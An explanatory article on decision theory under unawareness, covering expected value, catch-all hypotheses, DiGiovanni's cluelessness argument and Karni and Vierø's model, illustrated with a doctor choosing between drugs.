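# When One May Act Despite Unawareness, and Whether It Takes a Record of Success

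## What unawareness is and why it puts action in question

In decision theory and philosophy, an agent is unaware of an option, outcome or state of the world if the agent has not conceived of it, or has conceived of it only in very coarse terms. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and values. Its standard models assume a complete list of the things that might happen, which people seldom have when they make decisions. Economists and computer scientists have modelled unawareness since the late 1980s, and philosophers have more recently taken it up as a general problem about rational choice. The problem is what entitles someone to prefer one act to another if their list of possibilities is probably incomplete.

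Suppose a doctor has a patient with a chronic illness that an established treatment keeps in check. A new drug has passed its trials and may work better. The doctor knows the drug's common side effects and roughly how often they occur. The drug may also have effects that neither she nor anyone else has ever thought of.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

The doctor is uncertain whether the drug will make her patient nauseous. Nausea is on her list of possibilities, but she may not even have a good estimate of its probability. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Later theorists let an agent hold a range of probabilities instead of one number, such as "between 45 and 55 percent" for heads on a coin that nobody has tested. But as Svetlova and van Elst (2014) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches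 to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, all these approaches treat the list of possibilities as complete and only the probabilities as in doubt.

Unawareness means that a person's list of possibilities leaves something out. The doctor gives no weight to the effect she has missed because she has not considered it. This differs from assigning it probability zero, which would require her to consider the effect and dismiss it.

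How much counts as unawareness depends on where one draws the line around "conceiving". Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, draw it generously. On their definition an agent is aware of a possibility in a decision situation just in case she could factor it into the decision there and then, without gathering evidence or reflecting further. A doctor in 1850 who had no concept of a virus was unaware of viral infection, and so, for the length of one appointment, is a modern doctor who forgets that her patient has an allergy. Steele and Stefánsson accept this result, because the missing possibility is equally absent from the reasoning in both cases. (They prefer the term "limited awareness", since awareness comes in degrees.)

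The gap can lie in different parts of a decision. The doctor may be unaware of an option, such as a third treatment or a lower dose that would work. She may be unaware of an outcome, such as a slow loss of hearing that no one has connected with this type of drug. Or she may be unaware of a state of the world, a fact outside her control that determines which outcome an act will have. For example, she may know what liver failure is but have no idea that a certain inherited enzyme makes this drug cause it.

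Unawareness of outcomes and unawareness of states tend to occur together. In Vierø's model (*Lost in objective translation*, 2022), a state specifies which outcome each available act would bring. Her example is a vaccination decision with two acts and two known outcomes, healthy and sick, which makes 2² = 4 states. Adding a third outcome, "none of the above", makes 3² = 9 states, five of which involve the unknown outcome. One missing outcome can therefore mean that more than half of the states are missing too. Missing options have received less attention. Svetlova and van Elst complained in 2014 that economists had largely left actions and consequences out of the discussion. Steele and Stefánsson also set options aside, though they suggest that their model could probably accommodate them.

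### Where the calculation breaks

The usual method for comparing acts is expected value. One lists the acts, lists the states, gives each state a probability and each combination of act and state a value, and then takes for each act the average value weighted by probability:

EV(act) = the sum, over all states, of P(state) × V(act in that state)

Suppose the doctor scores outcomes from 0, the patient's death, to 100, full health. The numbers are invented.

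| | The drug would work in this patient (probability 0.7) | The drug would fail in this patient (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the new drug | 90 | 40 |
| Keep the old treatment | 60 | 60 |

The new drug has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75. The old treatment has 60. The doctor should prescribe the drug, by a margin of 15 points. (The same probabilities apply to both rows because her choice has no influence on whether the drug would work in this patient. Where the choice does have an influence, one uses the probability of each state given the act.)

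Suppose some patients carry a trait that makes the drug poisonous to them, but nobody has thought of it, so the table has no column for it. The calculation still gives 75, so the doctor can't tell from the result that a column is missing. She made the mistake earlier, when she divided all her probability between the two columns she had drawn. Since 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1, she has no probability left for a third column, and she has no values to put in its cells either.

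Someone who knew about the trait could calculate how much the omission matters. If the missing state has probability q, and taking the drug in that state has value v, the drug's expected value is (1 − q) × 75 + q × v. The old treatment is still worth 60 in every state, so the drug is the better choice only if q × (75 − v) is less than 15. If the hidden effect kills the patient, v is 0, and the doctor's preference survives unless q exceeds 0.2, which is a high probability for a drug that has passed its trials. But if the doctor's goal also covers other people, and the hidden effect would kill the patient and ten healthy strangers, the result is different. At 100 points for each stranger, v is −1,000, and a probability of about 1.4 per cent is enough to overturn the preference. A sign reversal is a discovery that makes an act that looked good on balance look bad, or the reverse. How easily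 one can happen depends on scale, meaning how far in space and time the consequences relevant to the goal extend. When only one patient counts, there is a limit to how bad the missing outcome can be, and the worst possible outcome gets worse as more people count.

When outcomes are described coarsely, a single cell of the table can cover outcomes that differ in important ways. The 90 is the value assigned to "the drug works", which covers both a patient who recovers completely and one who recovers but falls ill from the treatment ten years later. The doctor has given all such outcomes one number without distinguishing them. One response is to let expected value be a range. Two acts can then be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The next section discusses this.

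A missing row does less harm, at least for some purposes. If there is a third treatment the doctor has not thought of, the figures 75 and 60 stay the same, and so does her preference for the drug over the old treatment. But she is no longer entitled to say that the drug is the best thing she could do, only that it is the better of the two treatments she has thought of. So unawareness of options mainly threatens claims about which act is best, whereas unawareness of states and outcomes threatens the comparison of any two acts, even two that the agent can describe very well.

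### The catch-all, and how awareness grows

An obvious repair is to add a column headed "something I have not thought of", a single hypothesis called the catch-all. A doctor who adds it has awareness of unawareness, meaning that she knows there are probably possibilities she has not conceived, but not what they are. This is not contradictory, because although she cannot name a particular effect she is unaware of, she can notice that new drugs surprise people more often than old ones do.

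Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all is well defined if it has to cover every other way the world might be. To form the idea of everything left over, an agent would need some grasp of the whole from which to subtract the possibilities already listed, and she lacks that grasp. They accept some vagueness, since people reason with more or less abstract hypotheses all the time, and they allow a more modest catch-all that stands only for what the agent suspects she may have left out. This version looks manageable for the doctor, because "some other effect on this patient" is fairly definite, much more so than "anything else that might follow, for anyone, ever". Adding a column for the catch-all does not supply its probability or value, though, and whether anyone can defensibly assign them is a separate dispute with its own formal theories.

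Awareness growth is coming to conceive of a possibility one had not conceived of before. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two simple forms of it. In an expansion, the new possibility is incompatible with all those the agent already had in mind. Their example is a tenant who wonders whether the rent will go up or stay the same, then realises that the landlord may sell the flat. In a refinement, an old possibility splits into finer ones, as when "the drug works" becomes "the drug works and spares the kidneys" and "the drug works and harms the kidneys". Sometimes the same discovery could be either, depending on what the agent had tacitly assumed. If a doctor had always taken "works" to mean "works without harming the kidneys", becoming aware of possible kidney damage is an expansion for her.

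People can expect their awareness to grow and plan for it. A doctor who orders a blood test plans to learn something, and she can list the possible results in advance. If she asks her patients to report anything odd that happens to them, she also plans to learn something, but she can list very little of what they might report. Steele and Stefánsson argue that it makes sense to plan for this second kind of learning, even though its content is unknown.

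The history of sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra, is a real case of awareness growth, and a cheerful one. According to Tzoumas, Farrah and colleagues (2020), in *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors*, Pfizer began the preclinical work in 1986, looking for a way to widen blood vessels and so relieve angina, the chest pain that comes from a poor blood supply to the heart. Clinical trials started in 1991. As a heart drug sildenafil had drawbacks: it left the blood within hours, and in combination with nitrates, a standard angina medicine, it could lower blood pressure dangerously. Then healthy volunteers in the multiple-dose trials began to report erections. By 1993 the drug's prospects in angina looked poor, and the side effect gave Pfizer a reason to test it for something else. American and European regulators approved it for erectile dysfunction in 1998, and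 doctors wrote more than six million prescriptions within eight months. Approval for pulmonary arterial hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, followed in 2005. (Vierø, who also uses sildenafil as an example, has the story the wrong way round and puts the lung disease first.)

Foreseeing this effect required no new concept. Researchers had identified the role of nitric oxide in erections in 1990, a year before the trials began, and sildenafil works by prolonging the action of nitric oxide. Yet apparently nobody considered the possibility, perhaps because doctors of the time attributed erectile dysfunction mainly to psychological causes, as *The Potential Role of Sildenafil in Cancer Management through EPR Augmentation* recounts.

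The case also shows why we shouldn't equate the unknown with danger. If Pfizer's researchers had added a catch-all to their table in 1991 and given it a large negative value, they would have been wrong about what mattered most. Knowing that we are unaware of some possibilities is not by itself a reason to expect them to be good or bad. Vierø argues that people nevertheless expect different surprises from different acts, "something good" from one and "something terrible" from another, and that these expectations rightly influence choice. If this is right, the doctor cannot assume that the unknown effects of the new drug and the old treatment cancel out, because she can draw on decades of other doctors' experience with the old treatment but only a few years with the new drug.

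### Ranking, forbidding, and the question at issue

So far the doctor has been trying to rank her options, which requires comparing every pair of acts using the whole table. She might instead follow a rule such as "never give a patient an experimental drug without consent". This is a non-optimising prohibition, meaning that it forbids a kind of act without ranking the remaining acts or seeking the best of them. To apply the rule, she has to recognise what kind of act she is about to perform, which doesn't require a column for effects that nobody has conceived of. She may still need that column to justify having the rule.

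The question is what must be true of an agent's knowledge for the agent to be justified in preferring one act to another. A good result does not show that the preference was justified. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland, which built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when imported coal seemed to some people a workable alternative. Hydropower was arguably the right choice, but one of the best reasons for it, its much smaller effect on the climate, played no part in the decision. The Icelanders may have had other adequate reasons, and if so, those reasons justified their preference, not the later discovery about the climate.

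Proposed answers differ most when the goal is the impartial good, which counts value equally for everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live. The forum post *Cluelessness* holds that to prefer an act, one must expect that one's "epistemically idealized self", a version of oneself without the usual defects of knowledge and reasoning, would judge its expected total consequences to be better. A doctor considering only her patient's next year can perhaps say what this idealized self would conclude, but it is much less obvious that she can when she considers everyone who will ever live.

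Having to choose does not give the doctor a reason to prefer one option over another. She does have to choose, since sending the patient home untreated is also an act and would have its own row in the table. Similarly, a person with a fire behind her and two unmarked doors in front of her must take one of them, but she has no reason to prefer the left. If the doctor's knowledge does not support a preference, she may decide on some other basis, such as a professional rule or the patient's wishes.

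Blame is also a separate question. If the drug does harm through a mechanism that no scientist had imagined, nobody will blame the doctor for missing it, but that doesn't settle whether she had good grounds for thinking the drug the better choice. The doctor who forgot the allergy was just as unaware on Steele and Stefánsson's definition, yet she may well be to blame, because checking the patient's notes would have reminded her of it.

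## The view that acting needs understanding and past success

Anthony DiGiovanni gave one answer in 2025, in a sequence of four essays for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, and restated it in *Cluelessness* in June 2026. He concludes that if the goal is the impartial good, nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other. He thinks the same reasoning does not make everyday acts such as eating lunch irrational, and he explains why with two conditions under which people can safely ignore what they are unaware of.

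### The sandwich

Someone about to eat a sandwich has not thought of every way it could harm her. It might kill her in a way she hasn't considered, and she needs a reason to think this very improbable. Suppose lunch is worth 1 point to her and dying is worth minus a million. By the same calculation as for the doctor's drug, eating is better than going hungry only if the probability of such a death is below about one in a million.

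DiGiovanni's first reason for confidence is that the person eating lunch understands the mechanisms involved. At the level of detail that matters for surviving lunch, bread, cheese and digestion are simple enough for her to predict that she will be fine. The prediction could fail badly only if there were a mechanism for which she has no evidence, such as a reaction between bread and cheese that is fatal on one day of the year. Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than the evidence calls for, counts against such a mechanism, and she could just as easily invent one that makes skipping lunch fatal. DiGiovanni points out that people already rely on principles like this to dismiss radical scepticism. He admits that the principles are vague, but a vague principle can still apply clearly in a particular case, just as "tall" is vague but clearly doesn't describe an adult of four feet.

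She also gets frequent feedback, because people eat several times a day and usually find out quickly if a meal was dangerous. They have therefore had many chances to correct their beliefs about food. Much of what they have learned is tacit. Someone who can't explain digestion can still smell that the ham has gone off. This feedback works best for effects that are quick and easy to notice. She would learn much less from it about an ingredient that slightly raised her risk of cancer thirty years later.

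DiGiovanni's second reason is past success, and it applies even to everyday problems whose mechanisms people don't understand. People have solved countless problems on this scale, and the surprises they met were mostly minor variations on what they already believed. So they can expect similar success in a new case unless they have a particular reason to think it different. The doctor may not know how the old treatment acts on her patient's cells, but she knows that it has helped patients for decades. If her next patient is pregnant and the earlier ones were not, she has a reason to treat the case as different, and the old successes are weaker evidence that the treatment will help.

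How much a record can support depends on its length. Someone who has safely eaten 20,000 sandwiches could still have faced a one in 20,000 risk of death each time, since more than a third of people facing that risk would survive that many. That risk is fifty times too high for lunch to be worth eating, given the numbers above. To conclude that the risk is below one in a million, she also has to count other people's lunches or use what she knows about bread.

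Whether understanding and past success justify an act depends on the scale of the effects being considered. The woman with the sandwich wants a lunch that does her no harm. If she asked instead how buying the ham will affect everyone, including farm animals and people born centuries from now, neither her knowledge of digestion nor her record of safe lunches would help. According to DiGiovanni, she can be justified in eating for the sake of her own health and still have no justified view about whether eating is better for the world.

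### How the conditions fit together

DiGiovanni's short summary, which he repeats in *Cluelessness*, joins the two reasons with "and". Suppose an agent deeply understands the mechanisms that determine an act's consequences on some scale (the understanding condition), and also has evidence of consistent success in similar cases (the record condition). Then she can trust her intuitions to take account of unawareness precisely enough to compare acts on that scale. In short:

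understanding and record → trust in intuition

This makes the two conditions jointly sufficient. It leaves open whether an agent who meets only one of them may also trust her intuitions.

In his discussion of everyday problems, DiGiovanni accepts a record of success without an understanding of the mechanisms, as long as there is no sign that the new case is different. His summary says only that a record together with understanding is enough. The two statements are consistent, since a record that is enough alone is also enough with understanding. But a reader who sees only the summary will think he sets a higher standard for everyday choices than he does.

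DiGiovanni writes that, for far-reaching choices, the less people understand the mechanisms involved and the more often their models have failed, the less justified they are in trusting their intuitions. An agent with a fair understanding and a mixed record would then have some justification, and whether it is enough would depend on the decision.

These differences affect what follows from DiGiovanni's claim that people have neither the understanding nor the record when they choose for the sake of the impartial good. Even if he is right, the summary alone doesn't imply that they should distrust their intuitions, because understanding and a record of success could be enough to justify trust without being necessary. The version with degrees does support distrust, since it makes the justification weaker as understanding and success decline, but only if people have no other good reason to trust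 their intuitions about the whole future.

DiGiovanni does not treat a record of success as strictly necessary. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forum in July 2026, a reader asked whether we are clueless because nobody can ever check a theory of the far future against what happens. DiGiovanni replied that, in principle, enough information about the universe, combined with good modelling and induction, could justify a comparison even if no one ever observed the outcome. But he thinks this would be very hard to achieve. Success at forecasting the next few years might not carry over to the far future, and a theory defended by argument alone would have to account for an enormous number of interacting factors and still be simple enough to use.

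The conditions also concern only when an agent may trust an intuitive comparison without working through an explicit model, much as an experienced cook can judge an amount of flour without weighing it. If the conditions aren't met, she can still try to work through a model, and she may find that one act is better. She may also have reasons that don't depend on total consequences, such as a promise. So DiGiovanni isn't saying that nobody may act without understanding and past success. In the outline in *Cluelessness*, he uses the conditions to explain why his argument against far-reaching comparisons doesn't also rule out ordinary ones.

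### Expected value as a range

DiGiovanni holds that under unawareness the expected value of an act should usually be a range, a kind of imprecise expected value that he calls "unawareness-inclusive expected value". We estimate an act's value "precisely enough" when this range shows whether the act is better or worse than the alternative. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, one act has an expected value of 2 to 5, and another has an expected value of −40 to 45. The first act is better than doing nothing, because its whole range is above zero. The second is incomparable with doing nothing, because its range includes numbers on both sides of zero, even though its midpoint is 2.5.

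Improving both acts by 1 point makes the ranges 3 to 6 and −39 to 46, and neither verdict changes. Incomparability differs from a tie in this respect. If the wide-ranging act had been exactly as good as doing nothing, 1 extra point would have made it better. Philosophers call such an improvement a "mild sweetening" and say that incomparability is insensitive to it. A large enough improvement does make a difference. Adding 50 points instead of 1 would move the wide-ranging act's range to 10 to 95.

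DiGiovanni uses a range because the agent has some reasons that favour a high figure, others that favour a low one, and no non-arbitrary way to weigh them. Her evidence and principles of reasoning don't narrow the range any further. It is therefore not a margin of error around a true expected value that she would find if she thought for longer.

The range comes from a procedure in DiGiovanni's *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). The agent lists the coarse hypotheses she is aware of and adds the catch-all. She divides each one into more specific versions and gives each version a value. Since she can't say exactly how probable the versions are, she uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. Each distribution yields an expected value, and these values make up the range.

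In her table, the doctor gave the outcome "the drug works" a value of 90. Suppose she now divides it into a full recovery, worth 100, and a recovery followed ten years later by an illness that the drug causes, worth 50. If she gives full recovery a weight of 0.8, the outcome is still worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If she gives it a weight of 0.2, the outcome is worth only 60. The drug has a 0.7 probability of working, and the outcome if it fails is worth 40, so the expected value of prescribing it is 75 with the first weighting and 54 with the second. The old treatment is worth 60. If the doctor has no good reason to prefer either weighting, the new drug and the old treatment are incomparable for her.

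Better knowledge could settle the matter. Suppose she learns how the body clears the drug and concludes that the delayed illness has a probability of at most 0.4. The outcome is then worth at least 80 and the drug at least 68, so the drug is better than the old treatment on every weighting she still accepts. A long record of healthy patients could do the same. DiGiovanni thinks an agent who meets the two conditions can be confident that her range would be narrow enough for a comparison, without having to calculate it.

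### Comparing two ranges

When both acts have a range, DiGiovanni compares them under each probability distribution in turn:

A is better than B if and only if EV(A) > EV(B) under every distribution in the set

Two acts are equally good if their expected values are equal under every distribution. If they are not equally good and neither is better, they are incomparable. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, January 2025) explains that this extends ordinary expected value to sets of distributions and leads to a rule for choice called maximality. Under this rule, an agent rejects an act only if some other available act is better in this sense.

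Two ranges can therefore overlap even though one act is clearly better. Suppose the new drug also comes as a coated tablet that prevents nausea, and that preventing nausea adds 2 points whatever else happens.

| | Expected value if full recovery has weight 0.8 | Expected value if full recovery has weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tablet | 75 | 54 |
| Coated tablet | 77 | 56 |
| Old treatment | 60 | 60 |

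The coated tablet is better than the plain one because it scores 2 points higher in both columns, even though their ranges (56 to 77 and 54 to 75) overlap almost completely. Comparing the ends of the ranges would be misleading, because the coated tablet would seem to be anywhere from 19 points worse to 23 points better. That method would even make an act with a wide range incomparable with itself.

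So the doctor can be unaware of a great deal and still have a justified preference between two acts, if the same unknowns affect both in the same way. But the coating is a mild sweetening, and both the coated and uncoated tablets are incomparable with the old treatment, so her preference for the coated tablet doesn't help her choose between the new drug and the old treatment.

Evidence can be a mild sweetening too. *Should you go with your best guess?* uses the example of an open letter, with nearly 34,000 signatures, that called for a pause in AI development. Suppose someone gives the signatories' opinion a little weight but can't say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future. If the letter reaches 40,000 signatures, she has slightly more evidence for a pause. She should take it into account, but she may still be unable to say which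 effect is more likely.

DiGiovanni also draws an odder conclusion, that an act can be better than doing nothing without being better than an alternative that lacks this advantage. The act worth 2 to 5 is better than doing nothing, while the act worth −40 to 45 is not. Yet the two acts are incomparable, since the second is far better than the first under some distributions and far worse under others.

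His own worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if their goals conflict with ours. He divides the long-term future into four possibilities, estimates how the research would change the probability of each, and multiplies each change by the value of that future. One pair of his estimates follows.

| Who shapes the long-term future | Change in probability | Value, version 1 | Value, version 2 |
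|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| All other possibilities | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both versions, the research makes an AI takeover less likely. The versions differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans, and that difference determines whether the research does good or harm. DiGiovanni also varies the research's effect on the probability of a takeover, which can also change the result from positive to negative.

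DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, so the example shows how the real range could include zero but can't establish that it does. That conclusion depends on his claim that nobody has good enough reasons to exclude either version. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, disagree about the general case. They doubt that any reasonable set of distributions includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. The dispute is about which distributions belong in the set, since a single pessimistic one can make two acts incomparable.

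DiGiovanni has no complete rule for which distributions to include. In *AMA*, a questioner suggested including either every distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out or only those that some positive consideration supports, and he accepted neither rule. He advises starting as if looking for a single distribution, and including all the candidates whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary. People will disagree about what seems arbitrary, so two careful people could follow this advice and reach different verdicts on the same pair of acts. He also concedes that the exact ends of a range are arbitrary. He replies that any exact model of our principles of reasoning will be arbitrary somewhere, because those principles are vague, but that using a single number adds further arbitrariness.

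Some philosophers reject probability ranges altogether. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities, using a variant of the Dutch book argument, which concerns bets that lead to a sure loss. *Should you go with your best guess?* partly answers this by arguing that even if a perfectly rational agent would have exact probabilities, that doesn't tell people with limited minds what their own probabilities should be.

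### The argument about the impartial good

DiGiovanni's argument in *Cluelessness* has three premises and a conclusion. He says that a person "c-prefers" one act to another if they prefer it because of an impartial comparison of the two acts' possible consequences.

1. The normative premise: to be justified in c-preferring A to B, one must in some sense "expect" that one's idealized self, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
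2. The conceptual premise: if one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, one has no argument for expecting the idealized self to rank A higher than B, lower than B or equal to it. A and B are then incomparable.
3. The empirical premise: because of unawareness, if for no other reason, our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

The premises imply that we aren't justified in c-preferring any act to any other, so anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one premise.

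The forum ran a competition for critiques of this argument in 2026, and *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* reports that it attracted 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning entries but did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni then corrected several misreadings, some in ways that make the view easier to accept than it first appears.

For the normative premise, DiGiovanni asks only for an expectation of what the idealized self would conclude, which can be rough and informal. Some entrants had read the premise as a demand to know that conclusion. For example, someone may have exactly as much reason to think that her idealized self would value an act at +10 as at −10, and likewise for every other pair of opposite values. She should then expect a value of 0, though she has no idea what the idealized self would say. A rule of thumb that favours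 A doesn't justify c-preferring A unless she can explain why the rule should track A's total consequences.

In the conceptual premise, DiGiovanni denies both that acts have exact expected values for agents like us and that we must always compare acts by a best guess. He objects that in both cases the comparison would be arbitrary, meaning that, all things considered, the agent has no more justification for one verdict than for another. A comparison can lack a formal proof or a complete theory without being arbitrary in this sense. But it can be arbitrary even when the agent has good reasons in favour of A, if she also has reasons in favour of B and can't tell which are weightier.

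The two conditions bear most directly on the empirical premise, because DiGiovanni supports it by arguing that we meet neither when the goal is the impartial good. We know little about how AI systems much more intelligent than people would behave, how a civilisation spread across space would develop, or how it would deal with others it might meet. He also sees a history of discoveries that reversed earlier judgements about what does good, rather than a record of success. The problem can arise over short periods too, because it depends more on the number and strangeness of the possible paths than on the number of years. If AI leads within ten years to changes that can't be undone, people trying to influence those changes now face as many unfamiliar possibilities as someone in 1900 who was planning for 2000.

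He claims that we have positive grounds for thinking that the possibilities we haven't conceived of include weighty reasons on both sides, and that we can't tell how these balance. Several entrants took him to be arguing from the mere possibility that something unknown counts against an act, but that argument would apply to the sandwich as well. Leaving the possibilities we haven't conceived of out of the calculation wouldn't be enough, because the ones we have thought of, such as "AI takes over", are so coarse that each includes futures of very different value. We have some information about those futures, but it points in different directions.

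DiGiovanni also thinks that lunch and the future of the universe differ only in degree. He holds that ranges are the right way to represent both, and that the range for lunch is narrow. A person's feeling that an act will improve the far future may carry some information, so he need not claim that intuitions suddenly stop working at some scale. But she has to weigh that feeling against whatever she can work out explicitly, and if that gives a range like −40 to 45, the feeling may matter no more than the extra point did. This leaves open exactly where a comparison becomes arbitrary.

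One can reasonably object that nobody has a set of probability distributions in her head, so the wide and narrow ranges may themselves be made up. DiGiovanni accepts that we can't measure our own imprecision formally, but he thinks we can judge informally that our grasp of one subject is much coarser than our grasp of another. It seems hard to deny that our grasp of the far future is much coarser than our grasp of sandwiches. It is harder to judge whether our grasp is too coarse for any comparison at all.

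Because the conclusion contains the word "any", a single pair of acts that we could compare on impartial grounds would refute the argument. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a critical dialogue posted on the forum, imagines a button certain to make humanity vanish at once. One of its characters argues that such cases make the most radical readings of DiGiovanni's thesis implausible, even though nobody will ever face that choice. Other critics say that some acts are obviously better than others from an impartial point of view, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers in *Cluelessness* that nobody can simply see that one act has better total consequences than another. Comparing the acts means weighing their consequences, so a person's confidence in the result can be no better founded than her beliefs about those consequences. He agrees that many acts are obviously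 wrong all things considered, but he attributes this to other moral reasons, such as the duty not to kill.

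## The view that the unknown can be given a weight

Some economists add a term to expected value for whatever the agent has not conceived of, with its own probability and value. Expected value then stays a single number, whereas DiGiovanni lets it widen into a range when the agent is unaware of too much. An agent who can fill in the added term can compare any two acts, even if she knows her list of possibilities is incomplete. She doesn't first have to show that she understands the mechanisms or has succeeded in similar cases. Karni and Vierø (2014) worked the idea out in full in *Awareness of Unawareness*.

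### Building the unknown into the table

Karni and Vierø start with a list of the available acts and a list of the consequences the agent knows about. They add x, meaning "none of the above", to the second list. The agent can't know in advance whether x stands for one unconceived consequence, many, or none. A state assigns each act either a known consequence or x. In Vierø's vaccination example, two acts and two known consequences give nine states, five of which contain x.

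They could have added x to a standard model, which takes its list of states as given. But they argue that such a model could give x a utility (the economists' word for value expressed as a number) but could not represent the probability that something new turns up, or how that probability changes once something has.

Economists usually infer what people believe and want from their choices, so Karni and Vierø admit only bets that someone could later settle. A bet that pays $100 if the new drug does something nobody has listed qualifies, because people can check whether it did. Bets that pay x itself are harder to settle, because the doctor can keep a promise to deliver "whatever new consequence turns up" only if one does turn up. Karni and Vierø therefore let an act pay x only in the five states that already contain it. This excludes an act that pays x for certain, and they think it far-fetched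 that anyone could have preferences about such an act.

The agent ranks these acts, and also lotteries among them, such as tossing a coin to choose between two bets. Karni and Vierø assume that her ranking obeys seven axioms:

1. She has a consistent ranking of everything on offer, with no gaps.
2. Nothing is so bad that a small enough chance of it always spoils a good option.
3. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery between B and C.
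4. She cares only about the chance of each consequence in each state, and not about how a lottery produces it.
5. If she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers to have it in any single state that she thinks possible, other things being equal.
6. She isn't indifferent among all the options.
7. Her ranking of what she might get in the states containing x does not depend on what the act would give her in the other states.

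Apart from the restriction on where x can appear, the first six are close to the axioms of ordinary expected utility theory. The seventh gives x the same utility whichever act it comes with. Karni and Vierø prove that an agent obeys all seven exactly when she ranks acts by this sum:

value of an act = the sum, over states without x, of π(s) × u(what the act yields in s) + the sum, over states with x, of π(s) × u*(what the act yields in s)

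Here π(s) is the probability she gives to state s, and u is the utility of a known consequence. The function u* equals u for known consequences and adds one number, u*(x), for the unknown. Only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

The formula separates the doctor's belief that something indescribable will happen from her attitude towards it. The belief is the total probability of the states containing x. The attitude is u*(x), which Karni and Vierø interpret as fear, excitement or indifference. Bets can measure the belief alone. If the doctor is equally happy with a lottery ticket that has a 90 per cent chance of a prize and a bet that gives the same prize if neither treatment does anything undescribed, she gives the unknown a probability of 10 per cent. Her dread of it makes no difference,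 because x is not a prize in either option.

Choices can also reveal whether someone thinks her list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Karni and Vierø describe a person who bets that a new medicine is more likely to succeed than an old one, and then takes the old one. This would make no sense if she believed success and failure were the only possibilities, but it could be reasonable if she worries about side effects nobody has seen yet and thinks the new medicine is more likely to have them.

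### When the doctor switches

Karni and Vierø illustrate the theory with an established drug and a newly approved one but give no numbers, so we can use the doctor's figures. Success is again worth 90 and failure 40. Leaving surprises aside, the old treatment succeeds with probability 0.4 and the new drug with 0.7, so their values are still 60 and 75. Now suppose the doctor is sure that the old treatment holds no surprises but assigns a probability of 0.1 to the new drug doing something undescribed.

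| State | Probability | Old treatment | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would succeed | 0.27 | 90 | 90 |
| Only the new drug would succeed | 0.36 | 40 | 90 |
| Only the old treatment would succeed | 0.09 | 90 | 40 |
| Neither would succeed | 0.18 | 40 | 40 |
| Old would succeed, new would surprise | 0.04 | 90 | u*(x) |
| Old would fail, new would surprise | 0.06 | 40 | u*(x) |

The old treatment is still worth 60. The new drug is worth 0.63 × 90 + 0.27 × 40 + 0.1 × u*(x) = 67.5 + 0.1 × u*(x), so the doctor prefers it as long as u*(x) is above −75. Since her patient's death is valued at 0, she would go back to the old treatment only if she considered the unknown, on average, considerably worse than death.

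If the probability of a surprise is q, she switches when u*(x) falls below 75 − 15/q.

| Probability of a surprise from the new drug | She switches to the old treatment if u*(x) is below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −225 |
| 0.10 | −75 |
| 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 45 |

A doctor who values the unknown at 60 or more never switches, however likely a surprise is. Two doctors can also agree for different reasons. If one gives the surprise a probability of 0.05 and a utility of −225, and another gives it a probability of 0.20 and a utility of 0, both are indifferent between the treatments. We could distinguish these two doctors with the lottery ticket, but not from their prescriptions.

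The theorem takes a doctor's preferences as given and derives numbers that fit them, so it doesn't show that the numbers are reasonable. A doctor who refuses every new drug out of dread can satisfy all seven axioms, with a very low u*(x), and so can a colleague who prescribes every new drug out of curiosity. The axioms can show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent, but they can't justify a preference or provide evidence for 0.1 or −75.

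They also leave open how many surprises remain after one has occurred. Suppose the doctor learns that the new drug can damage the kidneys. This becomes a third known consequence, and x now means "none of these three". Karni and Vierø add axioms under which the old states keep their relative probabilities, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism. "Both would succeed" therefore remains three-quarters as likely as "only the new drug would succeed". But the probability of a further surprise may fall, rise or stay the same. When explorers found an unknown region of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA made people think they knew less than they had supposed.

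Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule because a newly conceived possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If thinking about kidney damage makes the doctor realise that the drug leaves the body too fast to work well, she should lower the probability of success relative to failure. They accept the rule only when the discovery has no bearing on the possibilities being compared.

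### Unknowns that differ between acts

In Karni and Vierø's theory, x has the same utility wherever it occurs. The unknown terms for two acts can still differ, because one act may be more likely to lead to x. But if both treatments are equally likely to surprise the doctor, the terms are equal and do not affect the comparison.

Vierø later gave up this assumption. Someone may expect pleasant surprises from AI that reads X-rays and unpleasant ones from AI in warfare, and a single u*(x) can't represent both expectations. She replaced u*(x) with a function of the act and the state, so the unknown effects of the new drug can have a different utility from those of the old treatment.

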